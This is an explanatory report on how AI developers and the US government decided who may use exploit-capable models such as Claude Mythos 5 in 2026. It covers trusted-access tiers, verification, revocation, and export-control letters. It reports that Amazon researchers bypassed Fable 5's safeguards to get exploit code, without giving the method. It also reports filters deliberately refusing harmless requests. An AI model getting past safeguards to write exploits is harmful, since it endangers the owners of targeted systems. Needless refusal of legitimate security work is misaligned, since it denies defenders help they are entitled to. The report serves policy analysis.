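# Who sets the permitted uses when dual-use AI capabilities are licensed

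## What a licence for a dual-use capability decides

In June 2026 the US government used a list to decide which organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic AI model that can find and exploit software flaws. The list included more than 100 institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that companies not on the list remained subject to a licence requirement until the government lifted it four days later.

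A dual-use capability is an ability that serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief, and a model that helps to design a vaccine may also help to design a pathogen. Developers and governments increasingly respond with licensing, which blocks the capability for the general public and opens it to approved users for approved purposes. This requires someone to decide which purposes to approve.

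"Dual use" also has an older, narrower sense. In export law it covers things with both civilian and military uses, and *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, quotes European and US definitions that both make this distinction. It contrasts them with a 2004 report on biology from the US National Academy of Sciences, in which the opposite of legitimate use is bioterrorism, whoever commits it. Military uses are not always malign, and malign uses are not always military. A contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that a drug for post-traumatic stress is benign even when army doctors give it. A highly lethal virus has obvious malign uses but doubtful military ones, since nobody could control it after release. The wider, benign/malign sense is the useful one for AI models, because suppliers also worry about ordinary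 criminals.

The label "dual-use" does not settle which uses to allow in either sense. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, argue that the term mixes description with moral judgement. They mainly criticise the habit of treating civilian uses as good and military ones as bad, but the same criticism applies to defining dual use by "legitimate" ends. Someone still has to decide what counts as legitimate, and in a licensing system that decision is the list of permitted purposes.

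A licence is revocable permission, given in advance, to do something otherwise forbidden or blocked. A regulator is a public body with legal power to grant, refuse or withdraw licences. One example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. An AI company can give its customers permissions that work much like licences, but it is not a regulator.

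A scientific body is a panel, agency or profession that others consult or empower because of its expertise. One example is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. Another contributor to the discussion in Issues in Science and Technology reports the board's settled view that "non-lethal" is the wrong word for chemicals meant to incapacitate people. That is a finding about what the chemicals do, and toxicology alone cannot settle whether the police should ever use them.

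### Four decisions and who holds them

A licensing system makes four decisions, though the people who run it may take several of them at once:

1. Which capabilities does the system cover?
2. For which purposes may anyone use a covered capability?
3. Who qualifies for a licence?
4. Does a particular request fall within a permitted purpose?

In export law, the first three are called the item, the end use and the end user. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the directive that first restricted Mythos 5 relied partly on a rule about items at risk of reaching a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". The firm doubts that remote access to a model counts as an export.

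One body need not make all four decisions. A legislature can set the covered capabilities by statute or delegate the task, as the US Congress did in 2018 when it authorised the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The British Parliament wrote the permitted purposes of embryo research into an Act and left a regulator to apply them. A minister chose the users of Mythos 5 in June 2026. A doctor who prescribes morphine makes the fourth decision alone for each patient, under authority the law gives the profession. Where no statute applies, a supplier can make all four decisions in its own terms of service.

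Experts can have more or less power over any of these decisions. For example, a minister might decide whether security firms may use exploit-writing models, with a panel of network engineers involved in the decision. If the law only requires the minister to consult the panel first, the minister can do the opposite of what it advises and face nothing worse than embarrassment, and only if the advice is public. If the minister cannot grant a licence over the panel's objection, the advice is binding and the engineers have a veto, even though the minister signs the licence. If the law lets the panel issue licences itself, the decision is delegated, and the minister controls it only by appointing the members and setting their terms of reference. A phrase like "in consultation with experts" could describe the weakest of these arrangements or something close to the strongest.

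It also matters which reasons the decision-maker may use. Technical grounds concern what a capability can do, how likely and how large the harm is, and whether a use works. An official who refuses to allow a test on a hospital network because it would probably crash the patient monitors is acting on technical grounds. Moral grounds are reasons that a use is wrong, or not worth having, even if it is safe and effective. An official would be acting on moral grounds if they refused to license a safe and accurate embryo test because they objected to parents using it to pick their child's eye colour.

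### A hospital test, step by step

A security firm wants a model that writes working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The firm plans to attack a hospital's network with the hospital's consent, a practice called penetration testing, so that the hospital can repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have published rules detailed enough to follow such a request through all four decisions.

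The first question is whether the system covers exploit writing. For Claude Fable 5, the weaker and widely available relative of Mythos 5, Anthropic classifies cyber work as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. It counts exploit development and penetration testing as high-risk dual use, and it set Fable 5's filters to block that class until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors.

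Experts can answer a good part of this by measuring how much a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, which changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A trick that made a model reveal the flaw would have been serious then, but it would give an attacker nothing now that every scanner detects it. Measurement does not settle where to put the line, however. Anthropic prohibits help with evading security software, though it concedes that defenders regularly use such techniques, because it decided that the danger outweighed the loss to defenders. Someone else could accept all of Anthropic's measurements and still decide in the defenders' favour, so even a line that looks technical involves a value judgement.

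Testing the hospital must then be a permitted purpose, as it is under the 6 October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The programme has three tiers of access to models including the Mythos line. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. The middle tier, Red Team Access, adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic bans some purposes in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference.

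The highest tier is for testing critical infrastructure. The examples given are power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, so it is unclear whether a hospital would count. The answer affects who decides, because Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier "in collaboration with the US government", which could mean a consultation, a government veto or a joint decision.

An engineer can estimate how many flaws penetration tests find and how often exploits leak. Whether safer hospitals justify handing out exploits is a value judgement, which is easy to miss because nearly everyone would say they do. US officials have come close to saying so formally by proposing a change to the federal security rule for health data that would require a penetration test at least once every 12 months, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for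 July 2027*.

The judgement is easier to see with a different client. Suppose a television producer buys a disused hospital network and hires the same firm to break into it for a game show. The consent is just as valid, and the danger is, if anything, smaller, because no patient depends on the machines. The engineer would have no reason to object, but someone who thinks a game show is a poor reason to hand out exploits still would.

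The third decision is whether the firm qualifies. Anthropic asks a testing firm for one of several proofs:

- accreditation under a testing scheme such as CREST
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- a listing as a body that assigns the standard identification numbers for vulnerabilities
- a recent credit for finding a vulnerability

A small firm with none of these can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic thus relies on professional bodies for much of the screening, though those bodies never see the application. Work for a client needs a separate approval. Under the usual form of that approval, the hospital receives finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model itself.

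These are mostly questions of competence and identity, and people with the right records can answer them. Deciding how many honest applicants to shut out is harder. In April 2026 Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once it had verified them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the two companies as responding to similar risks. Whoever decides access can also choose users without publishing a test. John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, said of the government's June list that "no one knows how these companies are picked", in a report carried by Hiru News as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*.

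The fourth decision comes up each time the firm types a request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models' answers differ by level of access, using a published flaw in a common toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards refuses, and may offer something safer, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. For a user in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for verified defenders, the same model writes the exploit. If that user then asks to run it against a live address, GPT-5.5 declines even at that level. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version in limited preview, builds the attack.

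Approval of the hospital job depends on whether the network address belongs to the hospital and whether the consent covers it. Someone with the contract and a map of the network can usually tell. If the hospital rents its patient-records system from an outside company, the hospital's consent may well not cover that company's servers. Anthropic requires organisations that test their own systems to confirm that a person with authority over those systems has authorised each test in advance. Whoever reads the requests has little need to judge whether a purpose is worthwhile at this stage, provided that the list of permitted purposes is clear. If the list is vague, that person ends up deciding case by case which purposes are permitted.

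### Why AI is awkward to license by purpose

Controls on dual-use technology usually work by identifying particular uses. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says this is inherently difficult for general-purpose AI because even testing for everything a model can do is a challenge. The same model can write exploits for the hospital job, draft the firm's invoices and answer a question about virology, and no existing regulator's remit covers that range. The brief expresses doubt that today's dual-use regulators have the expertise to spot abilities that cut across fields. It also says it is unclear whether the chemical weapons organisation or an AI regulator should act first if a model can help to make chemical weapons. Suppliers get round part of the problem by setting separate restrictions for each subject. Approval under Anthropic's programme,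 for example, loosens the cyber filters but not the biology filters.

The second difficulty is that the same output can serve attack or defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may intend to patch the code or break into it, and a closer reading of the request will not reveal which, because testers and attackers can use the same exploit. Anthropic holds that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A filter that reads only the request has little evidence of either, so it errs towards refusal. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which means that honest users are refused too. It calls this band a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

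A supplier sees the requests sent to its model but seldom sees how the answers are used. If it stores the requests it can look for patterns, which is why Anthropic by default requires members of its programme to let it retain their data. Export officials have a similar worry, which they call diversion, but a reactor vessel has a serial number and an address where an inspector can check for it. An exploit is text, so the tester can copy it to anyone. OpenAI writes that broader access will require stronger confidence about who is using the model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised, none of which a conversation with a model can prove.

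In practice, the suppliers mostly vet people and organisations, while applicants describe their purpose and promise to keep to it. Vetting users instead of uses works as long as approved users stay honest and nobody steals their accounts. Anthropic's programme therefore deals much more with passwords, managed devices and background checks than with the merits of what users want to do.

Governments have longer experience of licensing purposes, much of it in fields that have little to do with weapons, such as embryo research, controlled drugs, everyday uses of radiation and gene technology. These fields are relevant to AI because their laws make permission depend partly on the purpose of an activity. Legislators have had to decide who draws up the list of permitted purposes, how much say scientists have, and whether anyone may remove a purpose even if it is safe.

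## AI developers' own access programmes for cyber and biology

AI developers had to make the same choices about their own models without a statute to work from. In a trusted-access programme, a developer gives verified users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Each company wrote its own list of permitted purposes and reorganised its programme within months.

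### From refusal to revocation

Trusted access starts with a model that developers have trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Developers also run classifiers, separate automated filters that scan traffic for signs of an attack. OpenAI's filters can block a request, slow it down or pass it to a different model before the user gets an answer.

Approval mainly relaxes the classifiers, so the model itself can still refuse an approved user's request. In May, OpenAI addressed this by training GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, though it did not intend that version to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained the next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be more capable as well as to refuse less, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

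Applicants first have to prove who they are. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device used in addition to a password.

Successful applicants get a tier of permission, usually with limits on who can use it. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access, the highest tier, at 25. On its developer console, an organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in every workspace until it is back under the cap. Approval often takes effect only when an administrator switches it on for a particular team or project. OpenAI's programming interface requires users to state their access level with each request, and requests that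 omit it get the standard safeguards.

Approval from either company does not include "zero data retention", because monitoring depends on stored requests, though both make some exceptions. Anthropic also wants its staff to be able to review alerts from its filters. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support such reviews, so Anthropic limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with an exemption.

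As a last step, both developers can revoke access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for organisations, goes further. It lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary for the safety of its services "or its business", including cutting off a customer without a refund. If someone misuses the approved credentials, the customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, without a cap.

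OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began with a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Verified users could do riskier security work with fewer interruptions, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme. At every level, OpenAI prohibited data exfiltration (copying data out of someone else's system), creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

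In April OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused security work less often. The model could take apart compiled software to look for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI made its main argument for its approach in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), where it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and said it would automate the checks over time.

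That promise fits the identity checks better than the rest of the decision. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists what the company weighs: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". No document or database can settle the last of these, which concerns how much good the applicant would do and has little to do with safety. The television producer with the game show could fail this criterion even though the producer's test would be harmless and fully authorised.

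The permitted purposes are public but broad. The help page allows penetration testing, malware analysis, cryptographic research, threat intelligence and work on evading detection, as long as the user owns the systems or has explicit permission. The contract describes these purposes as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Authorisation is fairly easy to check, but the company decides what "legitimate" means because the word adds no test of its own.

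The word "defensive" restricts users more, most clearly in the extra terms for government users. OpenAI lets them do lawful defensive work for an approved government mission, and forbids offensive operations. Under these terms, OpenAI would refuse to help a national cyber command disable an enemy's servers, even if the command had full legal authority to do so. OpenAI gives no reason there, but the rule cannot rest only on doubts about authorisation. OpenAI has decided not to serve a lawful state purpose, and Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was over the same kind of decision.

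By August the scheme had become part of OpenAI Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders general-purpose models with relaxed safeguards, for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives approved users the specialised cyber models for testing exploits and deeper vulnerability research. At the time, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

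The tightest limits apply to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model but kept its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name those organisations.

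OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue. According to its help pages, Blue users still get Astra with standard safeguards, and only Red users get fewer refusals.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic began with a short list of partners. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic described these other organisations as building or maintaining critical software. It published no further criteria for choosing them, though it invited maintainers of open-source software to apply through a separate scheme.

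The permitted purpose was to find and fix weaknesses in the partners' own foundational systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected this to include penetration testing and examining compiled programs. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the first partners' usage was free.

In June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, adding to about 50 original participants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which suggests that Anthropic was looking for organisations where an attack would do the most widespread harm. That is a sensible way to rank organisations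 if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, but it gives a rural hospital almost no chance of becoming a partner, however badly it needs the help.

Security professionals who were not on the list could apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an earlier version of the program, which offered a single level of access to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models and was open to people with "a legitimate defensive purpose". The October version, which has the three tiers described earlier in the hospital example, replaced much of the discretion this wording allowed with detailed lists of evidence. Anthropic still warns that applicants who have the listed evidence may be rejected.

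Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, but new applicants for that tier must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access and show that they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure.

Most of Anthropic's absolute prohibitions cover acts that no client could properly authorise, such as extortion. The ban on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding, is an exception. Taken literally, it also stops a company from flooding its own website to test whether it would survive. The ban may be a reasonable precaution, since the same tool would work on someone else's website, but it rules out a lawful, defensive use.

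### Outside advice and appeals

Both companies wrote their own lists, and neither says an outside scientific body had to approve them. OpenAI says conversations with security leaders in federal and state government and major companies informed its approach. This is a weak form of consultation, because OpenAI chose whom to talk to and could ignore their advice.

CREST and similar professional bodies influence who qualifies at Anthropic, but they have no say over what their members may do with the model. The US government is the only outside participant that Anthropic names in its decisions on applications, and only for the highest tier. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not say whether that body would also choose the users or the permitted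 uses.

Neither company's published rules provide an independent appeal for refused applicants. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days and recommends this to those with stronger evidence. An organisation that requests too high a tier can still receive a lower one. At OpenAI, some applicants can repeat the identity check, but support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

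This has consequences when the company makes a mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a technical fault in its verification process, and it told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. One of them wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they had held approval for over a month, reapplied as instructed and were then rejected. Support confirmed the original fault but could not restore the earlier result. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user reported being refused after passing the identity check, and said that Anthropic had approved them instantly. Both complaints are unverified, and OpenAI may have had good reasons in either case, but under its rules the applicants could not find out what those reasons were.

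It is hard to tell how common such cases are, because Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures in their programme rules for applicants refused or legitimate requests wrongly blocked. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how many honest testers the filters stop for every criminal. Anthropic admits to false positives and says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. Admissions figures are more complete but still patchy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put Anthropic's total at more than 200 companies and governments in June. OpenAI announced "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams as a goal.

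### Biology

Anthropic keeps its biology filters in place for users approved for cyber work, even in the highest tier. OpenAI tightened its biology rules in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. It says the steps included stronger safeguards, more testing and work with external experts.

Experts who help design a filter have some say in what counts as dangerous. They have a say in which research is worth the danger only if the company asks them about that too. Judging whether research is worth the danger is harder in biology than in cyber. A penetration tester can produce a contract with the network's owner, which settles most questions about legitimacy. There is no equivalent owner who can authorise a virologist to study which mutations help a virus spread. A university can vouch for the researcher and the laboratory, but someone still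 has to decide whether the experiment should happen.

### Testing a model and controlling its uses

In April OpenAI gave two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), gives neither institute a role in choosing users or purposes. The institutes may find that the model writes working exploits or that a filter is easy to bypass, but OpenAI decides how to respond.

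Private evaluators are in a similar position, and often struggle to get enough access even for testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, addresses that problem. Its framework draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google funded the work.

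An evaluator may only need to send questions to a model (black-box access). Deeper tests may require access to its internal workings or a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deeper access gives a thief or spy more to steal. The framework therefore rates the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access. The risks include theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. The framework also proposes safeguards for each risk and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

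Hurel and colleagues' framework could make outside testing safer and more common, but it covers only independent evaluators, not government regulators. If every developer adopted it, evaluators would know more about the models' capabilities, though developers would still set the permitted uses.

### Should developers keep the decision?

The usual justification for these programmes is differential access, a strategy of giving defenders a powerful capability earlier or more fully than attackers. Its proponents would promote weak capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. They would choose defenders by how much depends on each defender's systems and whether it can keep the tool safe. In the strictest version, only a single operator, perhaps a government, has access to the model. The operator attacks other organisations' systems with their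 consent and gives them the results. A hospital could then have its systems tested without any security firm holding the exploits.

One advantage developers have in running such a strategy is speed. OpenAI created its programme, added tiers, released three specialised models and reorganised the whole scheme between February and August, when a legislature might still have been taking evidence. But developers can withdraw permissions as quickly as they grant them, and users have no notice period or tribunal to fall back on.

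Developers also know their models best, at least at first. They can measure what a new version does months before outsiders see it, and they can adjust a filter the same day. CAISI and the UK institute show that outsiders can acquire much of this technical knowledge once they have access. But knowing a model's dangers gives OpenAI no special insight into how much a hospital needs a penetration test or whether a state should attack an enemy's servers.

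Developers' strongest practical advantage is that they can see how their models are used. A regulator who licenses a laboratory might inspect it once a year, while a developer can scan every request. However, OpenAI warns that it may know less about the user and the purpose when a customer comes through another company's platform. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and judged that 15 already have working commercial technology behind them. Those ratings apply only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. They suggest that trusted access is better at stopping ordinary criminals than foreign intelligence services. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

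A law could keep these advantages by leaving monitoring to developers and having someone else decide the permitted purposes. One reason to do so is financial. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it profits from some of the permissions it grants. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, whose headline called the two companies "kingmakers". A security firm with the best model can take customers from one without it. OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its cyber models, and a developer would also lose a great deal if a paying customer caused a disaster. Both points are fair, but they give a developer much more reason to refuse dangerous customers than to treat safe ones equally.

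Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. OpenAI has a plausible reason to keep Astra's testers anonymous, because attackers could use a list of them to choose which accounts to steal, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for access. Before any of these programmes existed, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommended that companies publish the criteria on which they expand, withdraw or refuse access. Anthropic's October rules largely do this for its two lower tiers, but give much less detail about how it will weigh applications for the highest.

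Small defenders have the most reason to complain. Anthropic allows individuals to apply only for Defense Access, so even a highly skilled independent researcher cannot get approval for the exploit development that a firm's staff can do. Eight of the 17 companies that OpenAI named as early participants in April were American banks or asset managers. The best reply is that large organisations fix software that everyone uses. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and the repair also protects people outside Project Glasswing. Such repairs don't help a small hospital whose weakness is its own badly configured server, though the hospital can hire an approved firm if it can afford one.

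Users outside the United States depend on decisions made there. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic lists American partners, but the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also gained access. A German grid operator that wants the highest tier must still undergo a review involving US officials. In June, the US government itself chose the users of Mythos 5, showing that it was prepared to overrule the developer as well.

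## The US government's control of access to frontier models in 2026

Congress has not created a licence for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at any given time. But in 2026 the Trump administration gained much of the control that a licence would have given it, through an executive order and export law. The order, issued on 2 June, asked developers to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence, and by July officials were reportedly choosing customers for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

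### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for testing and releasing frontier models. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult several White House officials and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

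Clause (a) requires the departments to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help to design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The director of the NSA makes the final determination, but the wording does not make clear whether that means setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both.

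Scientists have little power in this process. The departments must consult NIST about the tests. Before the determination, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War, but the order does not name NIST among them, and none of them can block the decision. The departments share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that, days after the order, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its own evaluations. If so, outsiders have less information with which to check the NSA's judgement.

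Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with it to select those partners. The partners get the model before the public does, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

The threshold is technical, because testers can measure how well a model breaks into a defended network, but the order gives no criterion for choosing partners. Its stated aims for early access are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and thousands of organisations could claim to serve those aims. Officials could follow the order while ranking applicants by the number of people they serve, their need for help or their favour with the White House.

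An earlier part of the order comes closer to setting a priority for access. It directs Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for public authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If officials acted on this, a rural hospital would have a better chance of getting access than it had with Project Glasswing.

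The order does not list permitted purposes. The only limits on use mentioned in section 3 apply to the government, whose early access comes with requirements on confidentiality, use and disclosure. The developer's rules still determine what a bank may do with a covered model once it has access.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a power to license, but they can still use any such powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not rely on it to challenge its exclusion from the partner list.

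### The export controls of 12 to 30 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. (Some legal commentary, including an article on Mondaq, wrongly dates Mythos 5 to April, when Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview.)

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's version, in which Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

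At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company would need a licence until further notice to export either model anywhere in the world or to release it to any "foreign person". This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

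Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter did give a general reason, which was that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

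Anthropic disputed the evidence. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the order withheld a capability that a foreign intelligence service could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may have had information they did not share. They could also argue that a small bypass may lead to a larger one, and that waiting for proof is unwise with a model this capable.

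On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The annex was the list of more than 100 institutions that Semafor reported, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had the stronger safeguards, which suggests that officials trusted a list of users more than they trusted filters.

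Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Miller quotes him as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would make the shutdown harder to justify, but this account of the researchers' view comes from Anthropic, not CAISI.

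There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. The standard could give officials technical grounds for recalling a model, but they would be relying on criteria that the developers wrote.

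### A licence requirement in a private letter

Lawyers call the 12 June order an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally list controlled items publicly. With an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security can tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau had sent Nvidia such letters about exports to China. Its letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

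Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, ten days before the letter, the president had ordered three departments and several White House offices to work together on a voluntary framework.

The letter relied on the 2018 power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on the rule about military-intelligence uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule fits poorly, because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter applied to a Canadian as much as to a Russian. The letter also did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible.

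A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But someone who types a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights. The bureau said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the bureau's website. The letter depends on the bureau already having power over remote access, which a bill before Congress would grant.

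Commerce would probably point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a massive number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this. If a model's answers can reveal enough of its technology, giving a foreigner access to the model might count as releasing that technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

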